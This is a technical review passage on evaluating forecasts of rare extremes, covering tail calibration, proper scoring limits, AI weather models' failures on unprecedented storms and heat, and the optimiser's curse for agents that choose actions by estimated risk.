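*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a forecaster who passes this test perfectly but is wrong about every extreme. The true outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each day the forecaster tosses a coin. On heads, the forecaster predicts that the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and on tails, anywhere between 0 and 2. The values of F(y) are then spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 on heads and from 0 to 0.5 on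 tails, so overall they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as the test requires.

The true chance of an outcome above 0.99 is 1%. The forecaster puts it at 0.5% when the coin lands heads and 50.5% when it lands tails. The forecast is wrong every day, and on average it is about 25 times the true chance.

### The two parts of tail calibration

Allen and his co-authors define tail calibration by two conditions on outcomes Y above a high threshold t.

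*Occurrence.* Outcomes must exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply:

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1.

*Severity.* When an outcome does exceed the threshold, the excess must be as large as the forecast implies. For each such outcome, let

Z = [F(Y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)].

Z is the forecast chance that an outcome above t would be no larger than the one that happened. Values of Z should again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that P(Z ≤ u | Y > t) → u for every u in that range.

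Both limits are taken as t rises towards the largest possible outcome, but in practice a tester has to stop at a threshold that enough outcomes exceed for the test to work.

A forecaster can meet either condition without the other. If a forecaster gives every loss above some threshold a tenth of its true probability, the severity condition holds but catastrophes happen ten times as often as forecast. A forecaster who predicts the right share of stormy days but on the wrong dates gets the average chance of a large loss right, but most large losses arrive on days forecast to be calm and are far bigger than forecast.

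Tail calibration can be stated in terms of the parameters an insurer estimates when fitting a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD). Allen and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that if the true and forecast excesses both approach GPDs and the occurrence condition holds, the forecasts are tail calibrated exactly when they have the right shape ξ and, in the limit, the right scale σ.

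### Reading the diagnostic plot

Both conditions can be checked on one plot. For each u between 0 and 1, it shows

R(u) = (number of outcomes above t with Z ≤ u) / Σ[1 − Fᵢ(t)],

where the sum over all forecasts is the number of exceedances that they predicted. If the forecasts are tail calibrated, the curve lies close to the diagonal R(u) = u.

Suppose 10,000 forecasts together predict 100 losses above $1bn, and 150 happen. The curve then ends at 1.5 instead of 1, because the forecasts understated how often losses would exceed $1bn. If the forecasts were right about the size of these losses, half of the 150 would have Z ≤ 0.5, and the curve would pass through 0.75 at u = 0.5. If the losses were also larger than forecast, fewer would have Z ≤ 0.5. If only 50 did, the curve would pass through 0.5 at u = 0.5, exactly on the diagonal, although the forecasts were wrong about both frequency and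 size. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting frequency and size separately.

They applied the plot to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Each original forecast was a set of 51 weather simulations, and two statistical methods corrected the forecasts' biases. One method assumed that rainfall follows a logistic distribution, which has an exponential tail, and the other used a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavier tail.

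Both corrections made the forecasts much better calibrated overall, and the logistic forecasts had an average score about 1% better. But their tails were too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, statistical tests rejected them on both occurrence and severity, with p-values near zero. The original forecasts failed the same tests, and their plots got worse as the threshold rose.

Allen and colleagues judge the GEV forecasts to be tail calibrated, but the test results were mixed. As the threshold rose from 10 mm to 15 mm, the p-value for severity rose from 0.01 to 0.83, while the p-value for occurrence fell from 0.13 to 0.04. The tests treat all observations as independent, but one storm can bring rain to many stations, so the p-values are probably too low. The tail was also not very extreme, since about one observation in 200 exceeded 15 mm, or roughly 400 in total. Rain heavy enough to fall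 on only one station-day in 10,000 would have appeared about eight times.

### How many trials it takes to catch an error

If a catastrophe either happens or does not, with no severity to check, the test only counts failures. Suppose an estimator gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000. A tester runs 3,000 independent trials and rejects the estimate if two or more fail.

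At the true rate, the expected number of failures is 3. The number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of seeing at least two is

1 − e⁻³(1 + 3) ≈ 80%.

If the estimate had been right, the expected number would have been 0.3, and the chance of wrongly rejecting the estimate would have been 1 − e^(−0.3)(1 + 0.3), or about 4%.

The test's error rates depend only on the expected numbers of failures, so an estimate ten times smaller needs ten times as many trials. Detecting a tenfold underestimate takes 300,000 trials when the stated rate is 1 in a million and 300 million when it is 1 in a billion. Smaller errors take many more trials to detect. If the true rate is only twice a stated rate of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 90,000 trials to get similar error rates, rejecting the estimate if there are 15 or more failures.

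Even then, the test checks only an average. An estimator that gives every car trip a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash, whether the road is icy or dry, will pass if that is the right average. A safety critic with this fault would be useless for choosing actions. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by the information available, such as the weather, and testing each group separately, but each group then needs its own 3,000 trials.

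### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only on the catastrophes that happened rewards people who always predict disaster. This mistake is tempting because there are so few catastrophes to learn from.

In their simulation, each outcome varied randomly around a mean that itself changed from case to case. The best forecaster knew the mean and forecast it. A second always forecast zero, the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew the mean but always added 2.5.

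| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| True mean plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts were by far the worst overall but the best for the largest outcomes. Those outcomes were large partly by chance, which nobody could have forecast. When the outcome was 2, for example, the best forecast had averaged only 0.67. The effect fades when outcomes are highly predictable, but few catastrophes are that predictable.

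The same thing happens outside simulations. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that reviews its demand forecasts after running out of strawberries by midday. The forecasts for such days will look too low even if they are calibrated. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. All four seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter when judged only on the quarters with the highest inflation, which makes little sense.

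Forecasters can face serious consequences. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

A more reliable way to check forecasts is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. A tester could take every trip to which a safety critic gave more than a 10% chance of a crash, and count the crashes. A critic that rated every trip this dangerous would fail this test, because nearly all the trips would have ended safely. But checking whether the trips rated safe really are safe still takes the thousands of trials calculated above.

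### Why average scores cannot distinguish tails

Another way to use every case is to give each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, and average the penalties. Such a *scoring rule* is *proper* if a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true distribution. One example is the log score, −ln f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density. Another is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS),

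∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz,

where 1(y ≤ z) is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Many forecasting models are trained by minimising one of these.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper scoring rule can reliably separate a right tail from a wrong one. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. Mix in a tiny share λ of H to make the forecast F = (1 − λ)G + λH. However small λ is, the heavier tail eventually dominates, so F has the extreme tail of H. But the forecast's expected score is worse than the true distribution's by at most

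λ/(1 − λ) × D,

where D is the extra penalty for forecasting G when H is true. Making λ small enough brings the two scores as close together as one likes.

Suppose that G is exponential with a mean of 1, H is a GPD with σ = 1 and ξ = 0.5, and λ is one in a million. For the log score, D is 0.5, so if G is the truth and someone forecasts the mixture, the expected scores differ by at most about half a millionth. Yet the forecast makes a loss above 50 nearly eight trillion times as likely as it really is. The opposite error is just as hard to detect. If the mixture is the truth and someone forecasts G, the expected scores again differ by at most half a millionth, but the worst losses are virtually impossible under the forecast.

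Scoring only the forecaster's estimate of ξ does not avoid this problem. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function is always minimised, on average, by the true ξ. The same is true of the largest possible loss. Less extreme properties can be scored. A quantile such as the 1-in-1,000 loss can be scored by itself, and CVaR can be scored together with the matching quantile. But *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score.

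*Weighted scores* are a partial answer. The weighted CRPS counts only the part of the integral above a threshold r, while still including every case. It is proper, and in the simulation above it put the extremist last again, with a score of 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster. Brehmer and Strokorb's proof applies to weighted scores too, however, and they have a further weakness when catastrophes are rare. If no outcome has exceeded r, every case gets the same penalty,

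∫ [1 − F(z)]² dz, with z running from r to infinity,

which is smallest for the forecast with the lightest tail. A forecaster who says that catastrophe is impossible gets a perfect score until the first one happens.

Lerch and colleagues saw this effect in samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution. One forecast was an equal mixture of the true distribution and a normal distribution, and the other was the normal distribution alone. As the threshold rose, the weighted CRPS increasingly favoured the normal forecast, although the mixture was closer to the true distribution.

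### Choosing the price of underestimation

Researchers can test estimators on events whose probabilities they already know instead of waiting for rare outcomes. An overestimate may only waste effort on a safe system, so they still have to decide how much worse an underestimate is.

Wu and Hilton's scoring rule becomes infinite when an estimate is zero, so Parulekar and Liu replace it with the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*. For a true probability q and an estimate p, it is

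B = ∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, with t running from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at p = 0, and the loss is always lowest when p = q. Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by q^(α − 2), so that a tenfold error gives nearly the same loss whether the event's probability is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion.

The exponent α determines the penalty for underestimating relative to overestimating. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is nearly five times as large, and when the estimates are off by a factor of 1,000, it is about 170 times as large. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods and 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

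This choice reverses the ranking of recombination and splitting, the two methods that work on a model's activations. The table gives their average losses over eight kinds of input, where lower is better.

| Language model | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| Two layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
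| Four layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

At α = 2, recombination's overestimates add little to its loss, while most of splitting's loss comes from a few severe underestimates. On the two-layer model, strings of hexadecimal digits account for more than 90% of splitting's loss. A developer choosing between the methods therefore has to decide for themselves how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

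The probabilities that this benchmark treats as known are themselves uncertain. In the runs that Wu and Hilton used to measure them, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion happened only about four times, so its estimated probability has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the events with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at α = 1.5.

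### Training forecasts to be right in the tail

If an ordinary score barely depends on how well a model predicts the tail, a model trained on that score may get the tail right or wrong by luck. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) found this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using three-day wind forecasts for 124 weather stations, mostly in the UK. They trained the same neural network 100 times on the CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. The networks had almost the same average score and overall calibration, but for winds above 12.5 metres per second, some were reasonably well calibrated and others were severely miscalibrated.

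They then tried adding one of two terms to the CRPS during training. The first penalized tail miscalibration directly, using the average gap between a version of the diagnostic curve and the diagonal. The second was the weighted CRPS. They tested both on three kinds of model: a simple statistical formula, the neural network, and a *generative* network that produces 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast. The table shows the change in each measure on later data, with positive numbers for improvements.

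| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| Simple formula | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

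The 187% loss in overall calibration was smaller in absolute terms than the gain in the tail, because the simple model was already well calibrated overall. Still, the weighted CRPS seems the better choice here, since it improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% in all three models with little downside. The direct penalty helped most when a network's tail was badly wrong, and could slightly worsen a tail that was already good.

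The penalty has to cover both parts of tail calibration, which are how often outcomes exceed the threshold and how severe they are when they do. When Wessel and colleagues penalised only errors in severity, the forecasts improved on that measure but became much worse on all the others. A model can score well on severity by getting the shape of the tail right while badly misjudging how often outcomes exceed the threshold.

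About one wind measurement in 40 exceeded the threshold, and there was not enough data to test a much higher one. Both added terms can correct a tail that is too light only if the training data contain outcomes above the threshold. If there are none, the weighted CRPS pushes the model toward an even lighter tail.

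## How learned predictors handle events stronger than any in their data

Weather forecasting is the best-measured case of a learned predictor handling events stronger than any in its data. A machine-learned weather model, like a safety critic, is a neural network fitted to mostly ordinary cases. Neither has an explicit rule for events beyond its data, whereas an insurer adopts one by fitting a GPD. Researchers can't let a robot cause unprecedented accidents to test its critic, but the weather often breaks local records, and forecasters measure the results. Researchers can also remove storms from the training data, retrain a weather model and compare it with one trained on all the data.

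Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network typically takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones. They made five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five copies of the model FourCastNet on each version, from different random weights. In the tropics, a central pressure below 988 hPa roughly corresponds to a cyclone of Category 3 or above.

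| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A random 25% of samples, none with strong cyclones | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong cyclones | All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% | Far too weak |
| None in the Western Pacific | Such samples from that ocean only | Partly successful in that ocean |
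| None in the North Atlantic | Such samples from that ocean only | Partly successful in that ocean |

The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. Each of the 25 models forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting conditions.

One of the storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles an hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the full data or on data with random removals reached Category 5, about a day late. In all 255 forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones, Lee first weakened, then slowly strengthened again, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. In ERA5 it fell to 960 hPa, according to an article about the experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues.

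The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts began a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted some of the first day's strengthening, but their forecast storms then strengthened much more slowly. When forecasts began a day after that point, when the storm was already stronger than any cyclone in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

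The models' ordinary performance did not reveal this failure, since they forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the other models did. The random removals show that the failure was not caused by having 25% less data. Engineers often train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but here all five networks predicted that Lee would stay far below its real strength. A safety critic with the same fault could pass every test on ordinary cases and then rate an unprecedented danger as moderate.

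For these models, a Category 5 cyclone was a familiar kind of event but stronger than any in their training data, which is meaning (b) of "never experienced". The same failure also occurs outside cyclone forecasting. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with a simple chaotic system. A neural network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on its whole range, but did very poorly on any part left out of its training.

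### When strong storms elsewhere help

The models trained without strong cyclones in one ocean did much better. They predicted that every Category 5 storm in that ocean would strengthen, and many of their forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the models trained without strong cyclones there did about as well as those trained on the full data.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may come from having fewer strong storms to learn from. This is plausible for the Western Pacific, which supplied about half of the samples removed from the "no strong cyclones" data, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which supplied only about 9%. Some knowledge therefore probably does not transfer between oceans.

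Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help the models predict strong tropical cyclones at all. The models trained without strong tropical cyclones still had plenty of examples of pressures below 988 hPa, from winter storms in the middle latitudes. But those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. Very low pressure in the tropics almost always comes with very strong wind near the centre, whereas in the middle latitudes it often occurs with light winds. The networks process all the variables together, so what they learned about low pressure in one kind of storm did not apply to the other.

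A system that detects unfamiliar inputs by comparing each variable with its worldwide range in the training data could have passed a Category 5 cyclone as normal, because only the combination of values was new. The result is also relevant to meaning (c), an event with a different cause, because the models learned little about such an event even from many similar extremes.

### Dubai's record rainfall

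On 16 April 2024, a storm brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth, as Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm.

The model GraphCast nonetheless predicted 55 mm of rain five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. GraphCast might have extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai, or it might have transferred what it learned from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere (*translocation*), many of which were in the training data.

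Researchers edited GraphCast's training data so that no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours, then trained the model further on the edited data. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the right winds and pressure patterns. The original forecast therefore seems to have relied on the distant storms.

The test is somewhat unfair as evidence that models can't extrapolate, because the edited data capped rainfall at 30 mm even in conditions that had produced much more. A model that could extrapolate would have learned that cap too. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because the researchers removed whole samples and left the others unchanged.

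GraphCast also underestimated storms that were well within the range of its worldwide training data. For five storms that produced 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although the training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Smoothing is part of the cause, since neural networks tend to learn broad patterns better than small, intense ones. Another model, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, when there was less smoothing.

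The Dubai storm was unprecedented only locally. For GraphCast it was closest to meaning (a), because Dubai's own record was too short to contain such a storm but the worldwide record contained similar ones. Similarly, a critic trained on a delivery-robot fleet's falls in many icy cities might recognise the danger when ice first forms in a city that has never had it, provided the robots fall there for the same reasons.

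### A benchmark of broken records

Single storms are weak evidence for general conclusions, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses every local record over land in two test years. The researchers divided the world into cells about 28 km across and found each cell's highest and lowest values for each calendar month across 1979 to 2017. Measured against these values, 2020 had 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. The cases are far from independent, since one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

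Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models mostly had smaller errors across all weather in 2020. But HRES had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

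The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their size. The models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each forecast had a soft ceiling near the most extreme value in the training data. The errors of HRES grew much less, and they hardly grew at all for cold records.

The learned models' predictions of when a record would be broken were also correlated. Zhang and colleagues infer that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. The correlation is only weak evidence for this, since forecasts that are often right will also agree. But if the models do make the same errors, consulting a second one would add little protection.

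### Why a perfect forecast can seem to have a ceiling

The errors may also grow because the learned models in this benchmark predict a single value and are trained to minimise squared error or something similar, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40°C, and tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed with a mean of 39°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The best forecast under squared error is 39°C, although the chance of a new record is 31%. If the temperature reaches 41°C, the forecast is 2°C too low, and if it reaches 44°C, 5°C too low. Even a forecaster who knows the exact distribution will therefore make larger errors the further the temperature exceeds the record.

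HRES is a single simulation, so it can overshoot as well as undershoot. Judging it only on days when a record was broken gives it an advantage, an example of the forecaster's dilemma. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that on such days HRES also had much smaller errors than the average of ECMWF's physics-based *ensemble*, a set of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions. The ensemble average looks poor at predicting records too, even though its equations do not depend on a historical maximum.

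Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and repeated one comparison using only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still did better. But Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and found that the ranking for heat and cold depended on which dataset they treated as the truth. Two days ahead, all three learned models did better than HRES on temperature records when checked against ERA5, but worse when checked against ECMWF's operational analysis. HRES was better at forecasting the size of wind records with either dataset.

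The soft ceiling is therefore less certain than it first appeared, at least for temperature. The objection does not undermine the cyclone experiment. All 25 models had the same training objective and were tested on the same storms, so the large difference between them must come from the training data.

A risk estimator trained to predict the average loss will look too optimistic whenever a disaster happens, even if its estimate of the average is exactly right. To show how bad losses could get, it has to predict their distribution.

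### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

Newer learned models also produce ensembles, which makes a fairer comparison possible. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. They used the *Brier score* to evaluate forecasts of whether a record would be broken. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the record was broken and 0 if not. The table shows results for forecasts three days ahead, except for the last column, which gives the range over forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

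| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF | Records observed per record forecast | Records hotter than every simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, physics-based | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF with statistical correction | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

Both learned ensembles predicted record heat at close to its true frequency, and their forecasts of its severity were also well calibrated. This is some of the best evidence that a learned predictor can be calibrated for events beyond a local record. Their advantage over ECMWF's ensemble was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where half of the records were hotter than every simulation in the learned ensembles and just over 60% were hotter than every simulation in ECMWF's. The advantage also became inconsistent when the forecasts were judged against ERA5 temperatures.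 ERA5 and the operational analysis each contained more than 600,000 cases of record heat in 2022, but they shared only 317,268.

Van Velthoven and colleagues examined more extreme events in the same year, using four learned ensembles. They scored forecasts with the weighted CRPS, which counts errors only above a threshold. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat ECMWF's by 18% to 34% when the threshold was the old heat record, and by 55% to 62% when it was two standard deviations above that record. One standard deviation here is the typical year-to-year variation in a month's highest temperature.

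That result is limited evidence of successful extrapolation, because only 28 cases of heat exceeded the higher threshold and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it happened, so much of the learned models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. Two of the learned models still predicted it more than twice as often as it happened, and the other two predicted it about a third less often than it happened. For wind records, most of the learned models lost some or all of their advantage at higher thresholds and longer lead times.

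Cyclones remain difficult for learned ensembles as well. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 cyclones. In 2025, the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the position of about 90% of the storms better than ECMWF's ensemble, but its peak winds were too weak and its ensemble was still miscalibrated. The predicted strengths resembled those in ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, even though the developers had trained the model further on the stronger storms in the operational analysis. A risk estimator could likewise learn a tail that is too light from its training data.

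None of these three studies removed strong events from the training data. A new local heat record may resemble heat the model was trained on from another region, just as the Dubai storm resembled events elsewhere. Success on such records is therefore better evidence about meaning (a) than about meaning (b). Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. No one has yet reported how a probabilistic model performs on the cyclone test.

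### Proposed remedies

**Adding simulated extremes to the training data.** Giving rare events more weight in training works only if the data contain some. In the cyclone experiment, the models trained with strong storms forecast new ones fairly well, which suggests that adding examples would help. Physics-based simulations steered towards extremes could supply them. Lancelin and colleagues produced heatwaves this way, and Hakim and Agrawal propose using their altered hurricanes as training data.

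As of 2025, generative models had not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own data, and Sun and colleagues trusted storms from these models less than storms from physics-based simulators. Tsao and colleagues have since shown that StormGen can generate rainstorms in a range excluded from its training. A physics-based simulator still gives better grounds for trusting an unprecedented storm, because its equations apply to that storm too. Many agents, particularly those that deal with people, work in settings with no such equations.

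**Enforcing physical laws.** In a real cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the wind approximately satisfies

g × ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the speed of the wind around it, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation.

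FourCastNet's forecasts broke this law within about 200 km of the centre. Models trained on the full data broke it about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, yet forecast the Category 5 storms far better. Breaking the law was therefore probably not the main reason for the failure, and enforcing it might not help.

Combining a learned model with a physics-based one has a better record. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found some of the largest and most consistent gains in such hybrids. In one case, a detailed physics-based model of northern China used forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a learned model, for the weather at its borders instead of a global physics-based forecast. This extended the lead time of useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain in the July 2023 floods from 3 days to 8.5. Hybrids can work well because learned models tend to be good at predicting where a storm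 will be, while physics-based models tend to be good at predicting its strength.

Zhang and colleagues suggest using extreme value theory in training as a possible way to improve extrapolation, but they did not test it. A generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) would give the network an explicit assumption about how the tail continues, but this may not help if the network's predictions level off near the most extreme values in the training data. The reinforcement-learning algorithm EVAC, for example, fits its GPD to its critic's predictions, so if those level off, the fitted tail will too.

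## Safety margins and the problem of optimising against a risk estimate

An agent that always takes the action with the lowest estimated risk will tend to take actions whose risk the estimator understates. An estimator can therefore be right on average and still be badly wrong about the actions the agent chooses. The estimate affects what happens because the agent acts on it, whereas a hurricane is no more likely to strike a town because an insurer's model understates the risk there.

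### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. Analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the recommended option will on average be worth less than estimated.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which also works for risks. Let Rᵢ be the true risk of action i, and let R̂ᵢ be an estimate of it that is right on average. The agent chooses action c, which has the lowest estimate, but the safest action is really s. Then

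R̂_c − R_c ≤ R̂_c − R_s ≤ R̂_s − R_s.

The left-hand inequality holds because no action has a lower true risk than s, and the right-hand one because no action has a lower estimated risk than c. The last term averages zero, so the first must average zero or less. If errors sometimes lead the agent to choose an action riskier than s, the first term's average is below zero, so the chosen action is riskier on average than estimated.

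Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk can lead an agent to greatly underestimate that action's risk. Suppose 100 actions each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2). The lowest of the 100 estimates is then on average 2.51 standard deviations too low, which is 2.51 × 0.5 = 1.25 orders of magnitude. The action that looks safest therefore has an estimated risk of about 1 in 180,000, roughly 18 times lower than its true risk.

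| Number of equally risky actions | Average error of the lowest estimate, in standard deviations | How many times safer the chosen action looks than it is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 42 |

Choosing from 100 actions is realistic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained agents with conservative safety critics. These agents sampled up to 100 candidate actions at a time and took the one with the lowest predicted danger. But the errors for similar actions are probably correlated, which weakens the effect. If three-quarters of the variance in the errors is common to all 100 actions, the factor falls from 18 to about 4. The common error remains, but choosing among the actions does not increase it.

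The effect is also weaker when some actions really are safer than others, though the corrected figures in Smith and Winkler (2007) show a smaller reduction than the original ones. Suppose an agent has three actions, each about 3.2 times as risky as the next. By the corrected figures, it picks the safest one 73% of the time, and on average its choice looks 1.9 times safer than it is. The original figures put this at only 1.3 times.

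Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by moving it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If true risks vary between actions as much as the estimates err, an estimate 18 times below the average should be raised to about 4 times below it. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior distribution. There may be little to base it on for a catastrophe that has never happened.

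### The policies an insurer wins

Customers tend to choose the lowest bid, so an insurer's errors affect which policies it sells, even though they don't affect hurricanes. Suppose five insurers bid for a policy that will cost $1,000 in claims on average, and their estimates of that cost have independent errors with a standard deviation of $100. The lowest estimate will average $884, so an insurer that bids its own estimate will tend to win the policies it has underpriced. Economists call this the *winner's curse*.

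According to Super Review, the reinsurance actuary Colin Yellowlees has warned that this happens when insurers compete for group policies. The Bank of England gave the London market a similar warning after ten years of falling prices, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Stop Cutting Prices, Bank of England Warns Insurers* (2016). Boomhower found that home insurers with coarser measures of wildfire risk charged relatively high prices in high-risk areas or did not offer cover there. An agent's designers could similarly require a larger safety margin where the risk estimator is least reliable.

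### Evidence from learned policies

Reinforcement learning repeats the selection at every update, because training favours actions with low predicted costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in two standard algorithms that limit cumulative cost, by comparing predicted costs with the average true cost over 1,000 episodes. The predictions were consistently too low. Each low prediction also becomes part of the training target for earlier steps, so the error spreads to the predictions for those steps.

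Their remedy, MICE, stores states in which the agent incurred a cost and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts this extra cost according to how far the predictions have been from the true costs. In simulated navigation and running tasks, MICE brought the predictions close to the true costs and greatly reduced violations, while earning similar rewards.

Adding a constant to every risk estimate worked less well than MICE, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. One possible reason is that a constant does not change which action looks safest. MICE can raise the estimates for particular dangers, but only if they resemble dangers the agent has already met.

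Some agents plan with a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts the results of their actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if an agent can vary its policy continuously, the model will rank some worse policy above a better one unless it ranks all policies in their true order. This holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

Small mistakes of this kind may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without a large one. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probability of anything that could happen at the next step. The model and reality cannot prefer opposite policies by more than ε each if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

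H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

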